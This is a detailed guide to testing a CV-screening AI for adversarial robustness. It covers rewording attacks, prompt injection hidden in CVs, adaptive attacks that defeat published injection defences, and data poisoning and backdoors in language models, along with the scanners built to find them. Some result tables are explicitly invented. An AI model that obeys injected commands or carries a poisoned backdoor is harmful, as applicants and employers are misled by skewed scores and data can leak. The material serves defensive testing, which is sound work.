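Defences that clean the input deserve particular suspicion. Diffusion purification, for example, adds noise to an image and uses an image generator to remove it, in the hope of removing the attack too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of nine sources and a testing tool, reports that this defence collapsed in 2025 once researchers calculated the gradients correctly and tested enough random runs. A majority vote over several runs did not prevent this. Using a language model to rewrite every CV in neutral prose before scoring would be a similar defence, and the provider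 should test it just as rigorously.

### Certified robustness

Some methods prove that no attack within a given budget can succeed. The most widely applicable is randomised smoothing, in which the system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

The proof rests on how little a small change can alter the vote. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. With two classes, the vote can change only when this probability reaches one half. That happens at:

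r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. No change to the input with an L2 norm smaller than that can alter the answer. The tester has to estimate p from thousands of noisy copies of the input, so she uses a cautious lower value, and the guarantee then holds with a stated high probability.

A radius of 0.64 may be smaller than it sounds. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes all of them equally, an L2 distance of 0.64 allows a change of only about 0.012 each, or 3 on the scale of 0 to 255. The RobustBench ranking allows a change of 8 on that scale. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, so p falls and the model makes more mistakes.

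The certificate also leaves a good deal uncovered:

- It applies to the smoothed system. If the provider certifies the smoothed version and sells the faster original, the proof is irrelevant.
- It guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong.
- It covers only changes within the radius. Rotating a photograph slightly can move it much further than 0.64 in L2 terms, although a person would hardly notice.
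- An attacker can make a larger change that looks natural and leads the system to certify the wrong answer. ETSI's list of techniques includes one designed for this, the Shadow Attack.

Other methods prove robustness by calculating limits on the network's outputs. One model on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between the two. Its accuracy on unmodified inputs is only 44.73%, which shows how much accuracy it loses by being so easy to verify. Verification tools can also contain errors. Talluri mentions a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established ones.

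For CVs, certificates of this kind are of little use at present. Nobody can add a little normally distributed noise to the word "managed". A tester can add noise to the numbers that represent the word inside the model, but a radius in those numbers does not translate into a set of wordings that an applicant might choose.

### Do small changes resemble real attacks?

Critics object that real attackers don't have to keep to the limits these tests set. A fraudster has no reason to keep a change to an image below 8 on a scale of 255 if a larger change also works. Small numerical changes may also look unlike anything that occurs in practice. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) make this argument about medicine in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, where small changes to pixels can create patterns that no patient or scanner would produce.

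One attack on models that diagnose disease from X-rays uses an image generator to reconstruct the X-ray, guided by a short text prompt. The attack adjusts how the prompt is encoded until the diagnostic model fails. Researchers measured the damage by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to one without it. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Under the attack, models that looked for a single lung condition scored between 0.39 and 0.56, and those that looked for many diseases scored between 0.44 and 0.49. PGD and two other standard attacks did less damage.

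Clinicians also read the altered images. Their interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the single-disease test but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. In roughly a quarter of the multi-disease cases, the attack may have changed the visible signs of disease, and the model may have been right to change its answer. Without the clinicians' readings, the study would have counted these cases as model failures. Any realistic attack test needs a similar check by subject experts.

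Passing a test that uses small input changes proves little about how a model handles larger or different ones. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective kind, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved.

Failing a small-change test is more informative than passing one. An attacker who can make larger changes can also make small ones, so a system that fails is vulnerable to both kinds of attacker. The test also takes few resources and is repeatable, which makes it useful for comparing two versions of a model. A provider could reasonably use it for that purpose and rely on more realistic attacks as its main evidence under Article 15(5).

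Whether an attack is realistic depends on how the attacker can reach the system. Someone who wants to fool a face-recognition camera usually cannot edit the camera's images, but can wear glasses with a printed pattern. Because the pattern has to work at different distances, angles and light levels, testers optimise it for its average effect over many simulated views, then print it and try it in front of the real camera. They should report the results for each condition separately, because a pattern that usually fails may still work every time at one metre indoors.

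In tabular data, the attacker can change only some columns. Suppose the first feature in the lending example is the number of missed payments, which the lender gets from a credit bureau. The applicant can then change only the other two features, and her largest shift is 0.05. Her score stays at 0.03 and the lender refuses the loan. A test that allowed changes to all three features would have reported a weakness she cannot exploit. The changes also have to make sense together, since an applicant aged 25 can't have 30 years of work experience.

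Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested three types of model on loan data from the Lending Club platform. They used four attacks, changing only features that applicants can influence. Three of the attacks use gradients and the fourth inserts extreme values at random. Models trained against one gradient attack also resisted the other two fairly well, but gained little protection against the random values. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection without making the models worse on ordinary applications. A lender that tests only the attack it trained against will therefore overestimate its security.

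Some studies use "robustness" to mean something other than resistance to attacks. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the AI Act, compares two studies of medical image models, one in which researchers attacked the model and one in which they moved it from Chinese to American patients. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes tests with natural image defects as a more realistic approach. A hospital needs to know how a model handles new patient groups and blurred scans, but those tests mainly concern errors under Article 15(4), not attacks.

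### Scenario B: the same qualifications in different words

In scenario B, an applicant rewords her CV to reach the top 20 without changing what a competent recruiter would learn about her. The limit on her changes is that the facts must stay the same, since a numerical budget such as 3% makes little sense for words. The test therefore uses pairs of CVs that state the same qualifications in different ways.

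Chen and Xiao (2026) show in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* how sensitive language models can be to wording. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five forms: a plain list, a padded version, continuous prose, a version polished in the style of an AI assistant, and one with errors typical of software that extracts text from files. A program rejected any version that altered the facts, and 505 of the 510 passed.

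Six small open models then scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared candidates in pairs. Depending on the model and prompt type, 28.5% to 45.6% of these comparisons had a different result when the presentation changed. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of pairs, but 29.6% of its results still changed.

These figures don't directly measure scenario B. The study restyled both CVs in a pair in the same way, whereas an attacker rewrites only her own. It counted a shift from a tie to a narrow preference as a change. The study also didn't search for the most effective wording, so a determined applicant might do considerably better. The models tested were much weaker than the best now available.

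Stronger models seem less affected by differences between CVs that are unrelated to qualifications. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on pairs of equally qualified candidates and allowed them to prefer neither. GPT-5, released in 2025, correctly preferred neither 98% of the time for software engineers but only 84% of the time for nurses. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, did so 37% of the time for software engineers. The paired CVs differed in both wording and signals of race and gender, so the study cannot separate the two effects. A screener that scores each CV separately also cannot compare two candidates and judge them equal.

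The provider also needs pairs with a real difference, as with metamorphic tests. GPT-5 chose the candidate with a single extra qualification in 83% to 90% of cases, depending on which model had written the CVs.

For the CV-screening system, the test could go like this:

1. Take 100 CVs from applicants who clearly lack a required qualification, and a fixed pool of other applicants for the same job.
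2. List the facts in each CV, such as employers, dates, skills and results.
3. Reword each CV using one of the attacks in the table below.
4. Have a recruiter who doesn't know the scores compare the new version with the list, and discard it if any fact has changed.
5. Convert it to a PDF and upload it through the normal page.
6. Score the final version 20 times and count a success if its average score would put it in the top 20.

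Step 4 is harder than it looks. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an attempt to test whether models prefer longer résumés. The program that lengthened them added generic lines about duties such as coordinating schedules, which made the candidates seem more experienced, so the researchers could not tell whether a model was reacting to the length or to the content. Castleman and colleagues checked a sample of 80 pairs by hand and had to remove four because of minor errors.

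Step 6 uses new scores because the search favours lucky results. If a tester tries 500 versions of a CV and picks the one with the highest score, part of that score is probably chance. Averaging 20 new scores removes most of this effect.

The results below are invented.

| Attack | Unqualified CVs that reached the top 20, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (the same CV scored again) | 1 |
| Synonyms chosen without seeing any scores | 4 |
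| The best of 500 versions, chosen by score | 35 |
| Words chosen with the help of gradients | 60 |
| At least one of the three attacks | 66 |

Even with access to gradients, the tester cannot simply follow PGD, because a small step away from one word rarely leads to another word. She uses the gradient to shortlist promising substitutes and then tries them. The last row follows the same principle as AutoAttack and means that only 34 of the 100 CVs resisted every attack.

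The difference between 4 and 35 shows how much an attacker gains from seeing scores. In this example, hiding scores from applicants would be a valuable control, but one stolen recruiter account would undo much of its benefit. The provider should also record how many words each successful attack changed and whether the recruiter found the result odd. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that, for medical images, the success rate alone is an inadequate measure because it ignores the size and visibility of the change.

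The success rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 80% for some types of attack on résumé screening, using 1,000 real LinkedIn profiles. An attack counted as successful if it raised a candidate's rating at all on a three-level scale. A move from "not a match" to "potential match" was enough, though many such candidates would still miss a top 20.

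One of their attacks hides keywords from the job advertisement in white text. The text contains no instruction to the model, so this is a form of evasion, but it claims skills the applicant may not have. The attack therefore breaks the rule that the facts must stay the same, and the provider should test it separately from scenario B.

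## How are language-model components tested for prompt injection?

Keywords in white text give the model false information about an applicant, whereas a hidden command, such as an order to award 95 points, is an attempt to replace the provider's instructions with the applicant's. The command can work because the model receives the CV and the provider's instructions as one stream of text and, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out, language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Database software solved a similar problem by accepting commands and values separately. A provider can label the CV as data, but the label is also just text, which the model may ignore.

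CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, distinguishes indirect prompt injection from the direct form, in which the attacker gives the system instructions while interacting with it. A manipulated CV has features of both because the applicant uploads it herself, but it fits the indirect form better. A recruiter who typed commands into the job description would come closer to the direct form. The tester needs to cover attacks by both applicants and recruiters.

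### Evasion or model flaw?

Article 15(5) does not name prompt injection, so the provider has to decide which of the listed attacks it falls under. A hidden command is meant to make the model err, so it fits the Act's description of an adversarial example. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats prompt injection as an instance of the problem that adversarial-example researchers have studied for a decade.

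One difficulty with this is that a paragraph of commands is not obviously the "small perturbation" that the draft standard requires. Another is that the model arguably made no mistake, because developers train language models to follow instructions and it followed one. The second objection is weak, since the system is meant to score qualifications and the score is wrong.

Prompt injection could be called a model flaw because the draft defines that term as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits. The notes to the definition mention "insufficient constraints on model behaviour", which describes the missing boundary between instructions and data rather well. However, every current language model has this weakness, and part of the fault lies in the surrounding software that joins instructions and data together.

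Prompt injection can be classed as both evasion and a model flaw, because the hidden command is an adversarial example and the missing boundary between instructions and data is the flaw it exploits. The provider does best to list it under both headings, since they call for different evidence. For evasion, the tester tries attacks and counts how many succeed. For the flaw, she examines what a successful attack could do, which depends on the design of the whole system.

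### Building the test

The AgentDojo benchmark, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024, simulates an assistant with access to e-mail, bank accounts, travel bookings or workplace chat. Researchers were still using it in 2026, and its structure suits most tests of this kind. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs each task with every goal in the same setting. The e-mail and calendar setting, for example, has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make up 240 of the benchmark's 629 cases.

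A test of the CV system needs the same parts:

1. A set of ordinary tasks, here the scoring of honest CVs for several jobs.
2. A set of attacker goals, such as lifting an unqualified applicant into the top 20.
3. Every channel through which outside text reaches the model.
4. A check on whether the attacker reached the goal.
5. A measure of how well the system does its ordinary work with its defences switched on.

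Injected instructions can reach the model most obviously through the text of the CV, but also through the job description and, if the parser passes them on, the file name and document properties. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared 13 models from six providers on two attack surfaces. As its title indicates, testing only one surface can miss weaknesses in another.

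The check in step 4 should examine what the system did. AgentDojo inspects the simulated accounts after each run to see, for instance, whether money has moved. Many testers instead ask a second language model to judge the first model's answer, but Debenedetti and colleagues warn that an injection good enough to fool the first model may also fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues also found automatic judges unreliable and verified their successful attacks by hand. For the CV system, the tester should read the score and rank from the database, because a model could write that it had ignored a suspicious passage and still return a score of 95.

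A success rate of zero can mean that the model is not capable enough to carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models from 2024 tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a useful control in AgentDojo, which is to run each attacker goal as an ordinary request. Similarly, the CV tester can put the injected command in the provider's own instructions. If the score still does not rise, the test case is faulty and its result cannot be used to judge security.

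Step 5 stops a provider from securing the product by making it useless. AgentDojo reports the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly during an attack, and the share of attacks that succeed. In the 2024 tests, a filter that searched for injections lowered the attack success rate, but its many false alarms made the assistant much less useful.

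AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, includes helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026), so a defence that ignores everything resembling an instruction will do badly on some ordinary tasks. The honest CVs in the test should also contain harmless text that a defence might mistake for an injection, such as a request not to contact a current employer, or a security researcher's list of publications on prompt injection.

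### Randomness and repeated attempts

A language model may ignore an injected command nine times and follow it the tenth, so the tester has to run every case more than once. Some researchers reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word each time. That helps when comparing models, but the provider should test at the temperature the product will use.

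A low average success rate can conceal an attack that works reliably. Suppose the tester prepares 200 CVs with injected commands and scores each one 10 times. If unqualified applicants reach the top 20 in 30 of the 2,000 runs, the overall rate is 1.5%. But if three files account for 27 of those successes, those files work nine times out of ten on average, and an unqualified applicant who copies their text will nearly always reach the top 20. The provider should report both the overall rate and the results for the worst files.

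The success rate of an attack means little without the number of attempts and the kind of system tested. Attackers can try one text after another, so a small chance per attempt adds up. The news site VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

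The number of attempts testers should assume depends on the scenario. A single applicant may get only one upload per vacancy and never see the score, which leaves little room for trial and error. But if a thousand applicants copy different injection texts from the internet, they make a thousand attempts, even if each applicant is limited to one upload.

The number of distinct attacks matters as well as the number of attempts. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that many successful injections may be one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left AI agents easier to hijack. The tester should group attacks by technique before counting them, since 500 rewordings of one command show little about how the system handles other attacks.

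### Published defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences. Ten mainly addressed prompt injection. The other two addressed jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain content the developer has forbidden, and these hardly matter for a CV screener.

For most of the defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested against fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposed an attack and repeatedly revised it based on how the defended system reacted. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table shows results for the automated attacks on some of the defences.

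| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Special markers separate trusted from untrusted text; the system repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both |
| MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
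| PIGuard | As above | 71% |
| MELON | The system repeats the task without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The two defences in the first row let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. A provider that ran only those attacks would have had an excellent but almost worthless test report. The adaptive attacks also defeated DataSentinel, the detector that flagged most of the ordinary résumés in Zhang and colleagues' study. It would therefore have wrongly flagged honest applicants while failing to protect the employer from adaptive attacks.

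On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This somewhat overstates the humans' advantage, because there were hundreds of them. Still, a provider that relies entirely on an automated tool will probably miss attacks that a few skilled people would find. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defences.

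The attackers in this study had advantages that a job applicant lacks. In the tests of filters, the attacking program received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues also assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Difficulty matters under Article 15(5), which requires measures appropriate to the circumstances. A filter that makes an attack take several weeks instead of ten minutes would stop most applicants who cheat, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the provider cannot claim on that basis that the filter would stop a business selling places on shortlists.

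### Results for the models of 2026

The newest models resist known injections much better than their predecessors. Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions that had worked against several models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which a model writes code, uses software tools or operates a computer through its screen. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once.

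| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Best model from another developer (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | – | – | 9.2% |

Most of the other developers' models had attack success rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts, so the choice of model makes a large difference. The rate also varies with the type of system. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use.

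These figures depend heavily on the test. The news site The Decoder earlier reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the same benchmark, less than half the figure in the September card. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reports and changed the test setup so that an older model answered some requests. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had targeted, because such models typically do worse, so the attacks were not designed for the models in the table. It warns in the same card that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

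Even an attack success rate of zero can be misleading. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm tested the automatic safety check in Anthropic's coding tool on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. An independent researcher, Johann Rehberger, then designed a targeted attack that worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from November 2026, reports successful attacks on leading models from every developer it covers, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the benchmark determines success by fixed rules rather than a model's judgment.

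The results are also hard to apply to CV scoring, because the Gray Swan attacks try to cause drastic actions, such as stealing data, destroying files or moving money. A model may refuse to do those things and still accept a suggestion that an applicant deserves a few more points. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, and many of the injections that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests did not look harmful. A supplier's results can help the provider choose a model, but they cannot replace a test on the provider's own scoring task.

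### Limits that a tester can check by design

Testing a filter, or a model trained to resist injection, measures the success rate of only the attacks the tester tried, and someone may soon find a better one. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

A limit in the surrounding software gives stronger assurance, because it holds whatever the model produces. If the model cannot send e-mail, a command in a CV cannot make it do so. An engineer can confirm the limit by reading the code and checking the account's permissions. She can then replace the model with a short program that always requests the most harmful action available, and check whether the rest of the system blocks the request. This test assumes that an injection has already succeeded, so testers don't need to find one that works.

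Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple defence that limits which tools an assistant can use. The assistant chose the tools it needed for the task before reading any outside text, and could use only those tools afterwards. If a user asked for a summary of her e-mails, for example, the assistant could read messages but not send them. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%, lower than with any other defence in the study. The limit did not help in the 17% of cases where the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. It is also unsuitable for tasks in which the assistant cannot know in advance which tools it will need.

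Limiting a model's actions cannot protect a result that outside text is supposed to influence. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains a command to recommend that hotel. If the assistant follows the command, it takes no forbidden action, but its answer is wrong. A CV screener has the same problem because an applicant's text has to affect their score. The provider can at least stop one applicant's text from affecting another applicant's score by sending each CV to the model in a separate request, with no memory of the others. An engineer can verify this separation in the code.

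### Scenario C, with and without e-mail

In scenario C, an applicant who knows the system's defences adds a command to her CV to reach the top 20. For a system that only returns a score, the test could go like this:

1. Take 40 CVs from unqualified applicants and make five versions of each, using different kinds of command. Vary their position in the document, and make some visible and some hidden.
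2. Base some of the commands on texts that circulate online. Let skilled testers write the rest and revise them after seeing the scores.
3. Upload all 200 files through the normal page. Also pass their text straight to the model, because the parser may remove hidden text and so conceal how the model would react to it.
4. Score each file 10 times, along with the original CV, and read the resulting ranks from the database.
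5. Score a set of honest CVs with the defences on and off, to see whether the defences change the ranking.

Now suppose the provider lets the model search the applicants' files and send e-mails to arrange interviews. The tester needs new attacker goals, invented applicants and a dummy mail server that records every outgoing message. In the first version, the model chooses the recipient and writes the text. In the second, the model can read only the current applicant's CV, the software fills in that applicant's address and a fixed text, and a recruiter must approve each e-mail before it is sent. The results below are invented and show how many attacks succeeded in 2,000 runs for each goal.

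| Attacker's goal | Score only | E-mail without limits | E-mail with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an unqualified applicant in the top 20 | 30 | 33 | 31 |
| Send other applicants' CVs to an outside address | Impossible | 6 | Impossible |
| Send applicants a message in the attacker's own words | Impossible | 18 | Impossible |
| Obtain an interview invitation | Impossible | 41 | Only with a recruiter's approval |

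The first row hardly changes, because none of the limits affects how the model reads a CV. The provider can lower that figure only with better filters or a more resistant model, and must measure it again after every change. The smallest figure in the table, six successes in 2,000 (0.3%), is probably the most serious, because a single success could expose the personal data of everyone who applied. The provider can remove that risk by changing the design, so it should not spend months trying to reduce the rate from 0.3% to 0.1%.

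The recruiter's approval is weaker than the other limits because it depends on a person's attention. If recruiters approve all 20 invitations with one click, an applicant who has manipulated her score will still get an interview. The tester should therefore test the approval step with real recruiters and a few manipulated CVs on the shortlist.

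## How are poisoning and data leakage tested?

A manipulated CV mainly changes the score of the applicant who uploads it, but an attacker who poisons the training data, or the model before the provider receives it, can change every score the system gives afterwards. In a leakage attack, the attacker uses the system to extract information about its training data or model. Poisoning and leakage both depend on what the model learned in training, so testers often have to train extra copies of it to measure either one.

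### Two kinds of poisoning

An availability attack makes a model worse for everyone. A competitor might flood the CV system with random suitability marks until its rankings are useless. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Scenario D, in which false marks train the model to favour one group, resembles a backdoor whose trigger occurs naturally in the favoured applicants' CVs.

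Ordinary accuracy tests can reveal an availability attack if the damage is large enough. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of poison. They measured the relative rise in perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts clean text. The rise Δ roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share r:

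Δ ≈ C × r^a

In a simple, smooth theory, the exponent a would be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training length. A tester therefore cannot calculate the effect of a small dose from one large dose, and has to test several doses on the provider's own model.

Accuracy tests rarely detect backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

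### Testing the pipeline

Some tests leave the model alone and examine the route by which data and model files reach it.

The tester first checks the origin records. ETSI's baseline standard requires developers to document where public training data came from. It recommends recording at least the source and the time of collection, because developers usually discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The tester can simulate such a discovery by telling the provider that someone stole a recruiter's password on 3 March and used it until 20 April. She then times how long the provider takes to list every mark from that account and every model trained on those marks. If the provider cannot produce these lists, the records are inadequate, even if they look complete.

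To test signature checking, the tester changes one byte of the model file and checks that the system refuses to load it. She then replaces both the file and its published hash, as an intruder who controlled the download page could. A hash comparison will accept the new pair, but a digital signature check will fail because making a valid signature requires the supplier's secret key.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can put malware in a model file, so that it runs as soon as software opens the file. The tester can check for this as in test A5, using a harmless model file instead of the PDF. Accepting only file formats that store numbers and no code removes most of this risk.

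Finally, the tester can add known false records to a copy of the incoming data, without warning the staff who check it, and count how many of the records they catch. In an invented example, she adds 60 false marks from one account in a single night and 40 spread over six months. Staff catch 58 of the first group and 3 of the second. The combined rate of 61% would hide that a patient attacker could get nearly all false marks past the staff. She should also count the honest recruiters whom the checks wrongly flag, since some have unusual tastes.

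None of this covers the web text that an outside supplier used to build its model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a study from July 2026, traces planted text from web pages through collection and filtering into a trained model. According to the study, Wikipedia, the target of earlier research, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training collection, so a supplier that vets only the best-known sources has checked very little of its training data.

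### How much poison does an attack need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to test whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure poisoning as such a percentage, which suggested that large models were fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

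The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. After training, the researchers added the trigger to 300 ordinary prompts and measured how much the output's perplexity rose. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly garbled.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger produced gibberish in models of every size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so more than 20 times as much clean data gave no protection. The researchers also tested fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number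 of poisoned ones. A test report should therefore state the number of poisoned records, not only their share of the training data.

The study has important limits because gibberish is a simple behaviour and the largest model was small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

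Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning survives later training. They poisoned only the first stage, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. At a dose of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, their largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. The trigger was a folder path containing a company's name, which a user might type innocently. When the trigger was instead a rare string of symbols planted in other text, the figure was 10.5%. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4%, in a single training run. Making a model take harmful actions thus seems to require much more poison than making it produce gibberish, although the two studies measured different things.

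Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, worked far better than imitations of conversations (92.7% against 3.2%). By analogy, a provider that looks only for fake CVs with high marks might miss an article claiming that employers always rate graduates of a certain college highly.

### Scenario D with a known dose

The provider can run a smaller experiment of the same kind on its own retraining process. Suppose the provider retrains the model every six months on 20,000 suitability marks, and a recruiter wants to favour graduates of the fictional Northfield College.

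The tester first works out a realistic dose. A recruiter who fills two vacancies a week marks 40 CVs, or 1,040 in six months. If one in ten comes from a Northfield graduate, and half of those deserve the mark "suitable" anyway, the recruiter can falsify about 50. Someone with four stolen accounts could falsify about 200, or 1% of all marks. The test then goes like this:

1. Copy the last set of training data and change 50 marks on Northfield CVs from "unsuitable" to "suitable". Make further copies with 200 and 800 changes, and keep one unchanged.
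2. Retrain the model five times on each copy, because retraining rarely produces exactly the same model twice.
3. Score 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name of the college.
4. Calculate the average difference in score, and count the Northfield CVs that reach the top 20 when their twins do not.
5. Measure how often each model agrees with honest recruiters about ordinary CVs.

The results below are invented.

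| False marks | Average advantage for Northfield, in points | Range over five retrainings | Northfield CVs that gain a place, out of 200 | Agreement on ordinary CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.7 | 1 | 81% |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 5 | 81% |
| 200 | 4.7 | 3.8 to 5.5 | 23 | 81% |
| 800 | 9.2 | 8.1 to 10.4 | 41 | 80% |

One dishonest recruiter has only a small effect, which the tester can hardly distinguish from chance. An attacker using four stolen accounts can give every Northfield graduate almost five extra points, and the routine accuracy check in the last column would miss the change.

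It is unclear whether collecting more honest marks would help. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that it might not, but their trigger never appeared in the clean data, so nothing there contradicted the poison. Dilution will probably work better here, because honest marks on other Northfield CVs contradict the false ones. The provider can check this by repeating the test with 40,000 marks.

An attack against a group may be harder to undo than one in its favour. Recruiters mark only the CVs in the top 20, so once false marks have pushed a group off the shortlist, its members receive no honest marks that could correct the model. The tester should therefore simulate several rounds of retraining.

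### Searching for triggers

With a model from an outside supplier, the tester does not know whether there is a backdoor, let alone what triggers it. Microsoft's scanner searches for triggers in models whose parameters are available. It relies on three tendencies of backdoored models:

- They reproduce pieces of the poisoned training text, often including the trigger, when the input consists of the special markers from their chat format.
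- A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less varied.
- Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole.

The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it could miss a backdoor that adds ten points to a score.

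A trigger may also be a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Other methods examine the parameters without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but an attacker who knew the method could train a model to evade it. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly labelled four of five backdoored models. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so it may help a tester decide which model to examine first, but it cannot rule out a backdoor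 in any of them. Another approach compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a model with known harmful and harmless changes. According to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), this approach reached an AUROC of 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5, but only with examples of backdoored models.

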